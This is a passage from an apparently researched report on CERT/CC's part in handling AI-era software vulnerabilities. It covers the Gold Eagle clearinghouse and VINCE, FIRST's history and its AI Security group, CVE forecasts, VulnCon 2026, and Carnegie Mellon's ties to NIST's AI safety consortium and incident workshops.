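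- discover vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real
- decide which fixes are most urgent, and coordinate the repairs and the distribution of patches

The administration launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. The Treasury leads it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

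Neither the order nor the White House (2026) launch statement mentions CERT/CC, VINCE or Carnegie Mellon. In its article on FLARE-AI, the university had written only that CERT/CC and other organisations connected to the system were "positioned to be links in that reporting chain".

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told reporters that the SEI had helped to build a platform for the "intake portion" of the clearinghouse, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. He also described VINCE, which The Record calls "VINTS", as a hub for coordinating and sharing information. Cybersecurity Dive, also reporting on the launch, called VINCE the core of the programme and said anyone would be able to report vulnerabilities through it.

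The SEI has since confirmed a role for CERT/CC in Gold Eagle. Paul Ruggiero, an editor at the institute, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that VINCE would take in the volume of reports that AI produces and use automation and AI to rank them. CERT/CC would then receive them for possible coordinated disclosure. It would therefore be involved before any vendor is contacted.

Accounts differ on how Gold Eagle relates to VINCE. On 14 August, CISA presented Gold Eagle as a software tool that screens reports before they reach VINCE. In *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Jamison (2026) writes that reports meeting the requirements for coordinated disclosure open a case in VINCE. K&L Gates likewise describes two platforms, with Gold Eagle sending selected reports to VINCE. But GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* places Gold Eagle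 inside VINCE, and Ruggiero said that VINCE itself sorts the reports.

CISA's version is probably the best guide for someone with a flaw to report, because it includes instructions. Gold Eagle is for AI-generated reports in bulk. For traditional disclosure, according to the Wiley alert, CISA tells people to "continue to use VINCE", so a researcher who has found a single flaw in a chatbot would have no reason to start with Gold Eagle. But these instructions date from before CISA's planned move to VINCE-NT. If CISA has moved its cases there, parts of the August accounts of VINCE may now apply to the new platform, and CERT/CC's share of the work would be less certain.

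### Who will read the reports

Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC was "not currently funded with enough analysts" for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months before a person reads them. According to the launch statement, the clearinghouse uses the government's existing authorities and resources, which does not suggest a large new budget. No public information turned up on how much CERT/CC receives for the work or which department pays for it.

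K&L Gates also asks how the Treasury can give work to an institute that the Defense Department sponsors, and the answer may affect what the SEI can do for the clearinghouse. The firm also says that an FFRDC must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, which may matter more to companies. A bank that reports an unpatched flaw would want to know whether this duty lets the Defense Department see the report.

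The legal protections are uncertain as well. Gold Eagle relies on the same 2015 law as the JCDC playbook, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The law had already lapsed a year earlier and been revived through short extensions. A senior official told reporters that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Even with the law in force, K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that sending a report through a university's platform counts as sharing it with the federal government. CERT/CC's independence helps make it a trusted recipient, but could also leave companies with less legal protection than if they reported directly to CISA.

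A central store of unpatched flaws would also attract attackers. Moussouris asks why anyone would break into a thousand organisations when one successful attack could yield all their secrets. The risk existed before Gold Eagle because VINCE already held sensitive reports, but more reports would make a break-in more rewarding.

### Whether it will help

The government's first argument for the clearinghouse is that it would reduce wasted effort. Several teams may use expensive AI models to search the same program while nobody checks an equally important one. If teams share their plans, they can cover more software, and if the clearinghouse removes duplicates, a volunteer maintainer might receive one good report instead of twenty versions of it. Officials also say that engineers from industry and government will work together on the fixes.

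Moussouris accepts part of this but thinks the benefit will be small, because Gold Eagle can coordinate only its own participants and researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, expects people to go first to the vendor or maintainer and to use the clearinghouse for flaws that need national coordination. CERT/CC has always had a similar role, and its small staff could manage that more easily than receiving reports for the whole software industry.

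The Linux Foundation runs a similar private scheme called Akrites, Chainguard runs Athena, and IBM and Red Hat offer Lightwell. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for the government to step in and would rather rebuild CISA. Some of these critics, most obviously Lorenc, have a commercial interest in the outcome, although Lorenc also says that the groups running the private schemes hope to work with Gold Eagle.

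Few of the experts Cybersecurity Dive interviewed defended the Treasury's leadership of Gold Eagle. The department has some reason to be involved, because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model. But Moussouris argues that disclosure depends on trust, which researchers and vendors have built with CERT/CC over decades but not with the Treasury. If so, CERT/CC's reputation may be as important to Gold Eagle as its software, and that reputation could suffer if reports sit unread.

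Support is strongest for help with patches. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can tell developers what to fix first and tell operators how to protect equipment they cannot patch. Speed matters because attacks now arrive an average of seven days before the patch, according to findings from the security company Mandiant reported by Cybersecurity Dive. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that small operators and local governments would benefit most, because they often cannot find these flaws themselves.

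But Gold Eagle will do little good if nobody writes the patches. Moussouris cites Anthropic's disclosure figures, in which maintainers had fixed only 97 of nearly 1,600 confirmed bugs. Sorting reports faster would not have changed that number much. Moussouris advises the government to record repair rates and patching times now, so that people can later tell whether the clearinghouse improved them. CERT/CC could supply some of that evidence from vendors' entries in VINCE.

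## Two memberships: FIRST and the AI Safety Institute Consortium

CERT/CC helped found FIRST, the incident responders' association, and is a member in its own name. Carnegie Mellon University is the member of the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, and CERT's role in it, if any, is hard to document.

### How CERT/CC helped to found FIRST

In the late 1980s the internet was one of several computer networks, and CERT/CC was chartered on the assumption that other teams would look after the rest. In the summer of 1989, CERT/CC, with help from NIST, began holding workshops to encourage organisations to set up such teams (Slayton and Clarke, *Trusting Infrastructure*, 2020). Seventy-nine people registered for the first one.

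A few months later, a worm called WANK spread through a different network, DECnet. Scientists at separate sites analysed it and made small mistakes that hid the fact that they were all looking at the same program. In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams created the "CERT System" to coordinate better. Nine of the eleven belonged to US government agencies. The name made CERT/CC sound like the centre of everything, and in 1992 the system became FIRST.

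NIST ran FIRST's secretariat and a NIST official chaired its steering committee, according to NIST's *Response Group Formed to Handle International Computer and Network Security Problems* (1993). The 1993 membership list names CERT/CC's sponsors as the SEI, Carnegie Mellon and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. CERT/CC and NIST had therefore worked together more than three decades before Carnegie Mellon joined NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium.

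Richard Pethia, CERT/CC's founding director, chaired FIRST's board in 1990 and 1991, and CERT/CC hosted the first annual meetings, according to FIRST's *Incident Response Hall of Fame Inductees*. CERT/CC staff also helped teams abroad start up and join FIRST. A new team needed a nomination from an existing member and approval from at least two-thirds of the steering committee, and CERT/CC's Barbara Fraser vouched for the team that served Germany's academic network. Slayton and Clarke see a practical motive for helping foreign teams, because hackers in other countries were attacking American networks. After two people in Denmark tried to get into NASA's computers, CERT/CC and the Danish police helped a local computing centre catch them.

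FIRST has since grown to include teams from more than 800 companies, government bodies, universities and other institutions in 110 countries (FIRST, 2026). CERT remains a member, and Tracy Bills of the CERT Division has chaired the board, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST expands its leadership team*. Bills's experience is in intelligence analysis and national programmes for sharing security information. I found no evidence that the chairmanship involved AI.

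### FIRST's AI Security group

FIRST's members can join special interest groups, one of which covers AI security. According to the group's page, *AI Security SIG*, its members want to help defenders use AI, especially large language models, and to understand how attackers use it. A third, looser goal covers weaknesses in AI systems themselves, such as leaks of private data, tampered training data and attacks on models. The members also plan to filter AI news for each other, sharing only what matters for security.

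CERT/CC's own AI work starts from that third goal, but the FIRST group doesn't take reports of flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw in a chatbot would still report it to the developer or to CERT/CC, though an analyst at either might learn something useful from the group's discussions.

The group's members intend to exchange presentations, papers, tutorials and code, but the page lists no finished work, so it is difficult to judge what they have produced. They may circulate any finished work among themselves, since outsiders have to ask to join.

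FIRST names four chairs of its AI group, Aaron Kaplan, Chris Horsley, Christian Horchert and Jeffrey Carpenter, and gives no CERT or SEI affiliation for any of them. A Jeffrey Carpenter joined CERT/CC in 1995, later managed more than 50 of its technical staff, and is in FIRST's Hall of Fame. The two Carpenters are probably the same person, because the AI group lists its Carpenter as a liaison, and Hall of Fame members receive free lifetime membership as a "liaison", according to FIRST's *Incident Response Hall of Fame*. But liaison status comes with the award, so it would not make Carpenter a representative of CERT/CC.

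### Counting the year's CVEs

FIRST also forecasts how many CVE records will appear each year, so that security teams can plan their staffing. In February 2026 it predicted a median of 59,427 for the year, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673. This would be the first annual total above 50,000. The forecasters used past CVE records and a new statistical model that accounts for a change in publication patterns in 2017 and 2018. They made the interval wider above the median because they thought the total was more likely to be far above the forecast than far below it. Their forecast for 2025 was off by about 7.5%.

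By the end of April 2026, organisations had published 20,293 CVE records. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) put this 46% above the forecast and raised the projection for the year to 65,632. Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, applied exponential smoothing, which gives recent figures more weight than old ones, to daily counts since January 2020.

The 46% is misleading because Gamblin measured it against a full-year forecast of 43,757, not FIRST's published median of 59,427. Gamblin gives no reason for the difference. The new projection is only about 10% above the published median and well inside the original interval. Scaling the monthly forecasts up to match that median would reduce the excess for January to April to about 8%.

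*Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, repeated the 46% figure in July and attributed the rise to AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. Gamblin's data mostly support changes in reporting as the explanation. GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source software, published 4,313 records in the first four months of 2026, up from 785 a year earlier. Many were for flaws that GitHub had already listed under its own numbers. Records from VulnCheck, a security company that numbers flaws nobody else has claimed, rose from 26 to 837. Together the two added about 4,300 records, roughly two-thirds of the excess Gamblin calculated.

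Flaws discovered by AI made up less than 1% of the total. They were most visible at Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, whose count rose 141%, partly because Anthropic's models were searching its code. One model found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and a newer one found 271 old bugs that it fixed in Firefox 150. Gamblin expected AI to matter much more in the second half of the year. The tenfold increases described at the CVE Program's July forum suggest the prediction was right, at least for the number of incoming reports.

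Neither FIRST's release nor Gamblin's update names a contributor from CERT/CC. The forecast is a poor guide to CERT/CC's workload. Nobody has to negotiate with a vendor when GitHub gives an old flaw a CVE number, and an analyst can spend a day on a false report written by AI that never becomes a CVE record.

### VulnCon 2026

FIRST and the CVE Program run VulnCon, an annual conference on naming, disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities. The 2026 meeting took place in Scottsdale, Arizona, from 13 to 16 April, days after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. SecurityBrief US's *FIRST conference highlights AI & CVE disclosure push* (2026) put attendance at more than 500, but *Best of VulnCon 2026* (Uribe, 2026), by a security analyst who attended, gives about 130 people in the room and 100 online.

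In the opening session, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). One way would be to let them issue CVE numbers, which 502 organisations could already do by the end of March. Johannes Clos of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, told the magazine he would welcome that.

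CERT/CC would probably welcome this too, since it prefers vendors to number flaws in their own products. An AI company with this authority could handle simple cases alone and leave CERT/CC the ones that involve several developers. The drawback is that the company would be the first to decide whether a failure of its own model counts as a vulnerability. A reporter who disagreed could still turn to CERT/CC.

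Jonathan Spring, who had co-written the 2020 paper on CVE numbers for machine learning while at CERT/CC, spoke for CISA at VulnCon in a talk called "AI Systems Are Software Systems". According to Uribe, Spring argued that many of the rules for assigning CVE numbers would work for AI as they stand, but that others need changes and a few need to be added. A trained model would count as something like a software library, and a dataset as something like a configuration file. This position is more confident than the 2020 paper's. The talk also shows that a researcher who changes jobs can bring CERT/CC's ideas to CISA without any agreement between the two organisations.

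The published accounts of VulnCon mention no current CERT/CC speaker, but they describe only a few of the roughly 60 talks and working sessions, so CERT/CC staff may well have spoken. One workshop walked participants through a disclosure case from the viewpoints of the finder, the vendor, the coordinator and the user. Such cases are CERT/CC's specialty, but Uribe does not say who ran the workshop.

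NIST has struggled to add details to every new CVE record in its National Vulnerability Database and has decided to concentrate on those it considers most important. In *Dispatch from VulnCon*, CVE Program board member Tod Beardsley (writing as todb, 2026) thinks this is less disastrous than it sounds because CISA now supplies much of the same information. Users who rely only on NIST's database may find some flaws listed without a severity score, including ones that CERT/CC coordinated.

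### Carnegie Mellon joins the consortium

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) in early 2024 to bring AI companies and their customers together with academics, government researchers and civil society groups. The members' commitments are clear only in outline. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote that members would collaborate on research, share good practices and help shape a common framework for AI safety standards. Neither the laboratory nor Carnegie Mellon gave the terms of the membership agreement when it announced that it was joining.

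In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Advances Trustworthy AI as Part of AI Safety Institute Consortium*, four leaders speak for the university: the vice president for research and the deans of computer science, engineering, and information systems and public policy. None of them works for the SEI. Martial Hebert, the dean of computer science, described a team from the deans' own fields of engineering, computer science and public policy.

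Further down, the university cites AISIRT as an example of its existing work on AI safety. It also cites another SEI project, a pilot with the Defense Department on measuring how far the military can trust an AI system. The university runs the SEI, so it could fairly mention both. It did not say that AISIRT had joined the consortium, though a reader could easily think so.

NIST's list of the consortium's first members has one entry for Carnegie Mellon University and none for the SEI or CERT. Some universities joined through a particular unit. MIT's entry names Lincoln Laboratory, a Defense Department FFRDC like the SEI, and Purdue's names a laboratory for AI governance. Carnegie Mellon could presumably have joined through the SEI in the same way.

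However, the list does not show who did the work. Johns Hopkins is also listed only under the university's name, yet Johns Hopkins APL announced that the Institute for Assured Autonomy, which it runs jointly with the university's engineering school, was leading the university's part. Carnegie Mellon named no such leader. SEI staff may have joined the consortium's working groups under Carnegie Mellon's name, but neither the list nor the announcement shows that they did.

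The list also includes AMD, Apple, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, five of the chip companies in the LeftoverLocals case. Membership could have given Carnegie Mellon's researchers another way to meet them. CERT/CC could already reach them through VINCE, and neither university described the consortium as a place to report flaws.

### After the institute became CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is still active within NIST. The federal government's AI Action Plan gives NIST, including CAISI, a task close to AISIRT's work. According to NIST, it must work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident response teams have standards, procedures and equipment that cover AI. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", the portable gear responders take to the site of an attack.

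The consortium's status and Carnegie Mellon's current part in it are unclear. A CAISI official helped present NIST's plans for AI incidents in May 2026, and the slides do not mention the consortium, though that does not prove it has closed.

### Other ties to NIST

CERT staff dealt with NIST on AI before either the consortium or AISIRT existed. Deffenbaugh, Tucker and three SEI colleagues sent NIST 16 comments on its draft AI Risk Management Framework (*Comments template for Draft SP 800-207*, 2022; the title is left over from an older NIST form). Three people from CERT wrote 13 of the comments, and two people listed as "SEI - AI" wrote the other three. The joint submission is better evidence of contact between the two divisions than the 2020 paper, though someone may have just collected the comments in one file.

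Shing-hon Lau of CERT made the most useful comment, which was that organisations should assess a whole AI system and not just the model inside it. In a typical system, sensors collect data, software cleans it, a model produces an output and a final step turns that output into a decision. A simple rule at that final step can block a bad decision even if the model is unchanged. CERT/CC had reached a similar conclusion about gradient descent. For much the same reason, Carrie Gardner, on the AI side, objected that NIST's term "ML security" was too narrow.

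Other comments were more speculative. Grant Deffenbaugh of CERT asked when an AI might become intelligent enough to gain "rights", and offered to work with NIST on the answer. NIST had invited comments and promised to publish them all, so the submission is evidence of interest and expertise but not of a special relationship with NIST.

The largest documented payment was the $6 million that NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon in 2024 for a joint research centre on the university's Pittsburgh campus, to develop ways of testing and evaluating AI. NIST's announcement does not mention the SEI or CERT, so the award is good evidence of a tie between NIST and the university, but not that NIST pays for CERT's work on AI.

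Violet Turri of the SEI's AI Division spoke at NIST's workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* lists her as "CMU" in the heading and gives her division only in the biography. NIST's slides also list "CMU" incident documentation among existing resources. No CERT speaker is on the list, which is surprising for an event about incident response, although CERT staff may have been in the audience.

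Speakers disagreed about how much AI changes responders' job, a question AISIRT's first lesson also addresses. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services argued that responders can keep their usual planning cycle and apply it to new things, such as models and training data. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity also wanted to keep the cycle but thought that AI agents break each stage in a specific way. For example, investigators cannot reconstruct what an agent did unless someone recorded the right conditions beforehand. Touhill had described the same difficulty in AISIRT's early cases, so Lambros's position seems closer to CERT's experience than a claim that AI incidents are ordinary.

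Turri compared records of AI incidents with those in aviation and cybersecurity. The AI records often rely on second-hand accounts and leave out details of the system that failed, which makes it hard for engineers to avoid repeating the failure. Turri recommended a federal database with compulsory disclosure and confidential reporting. CERT/CC already offers some confidentiality through VINCE, but it can't make anyone report, so compulsory disclosure would need a law or a regulator.
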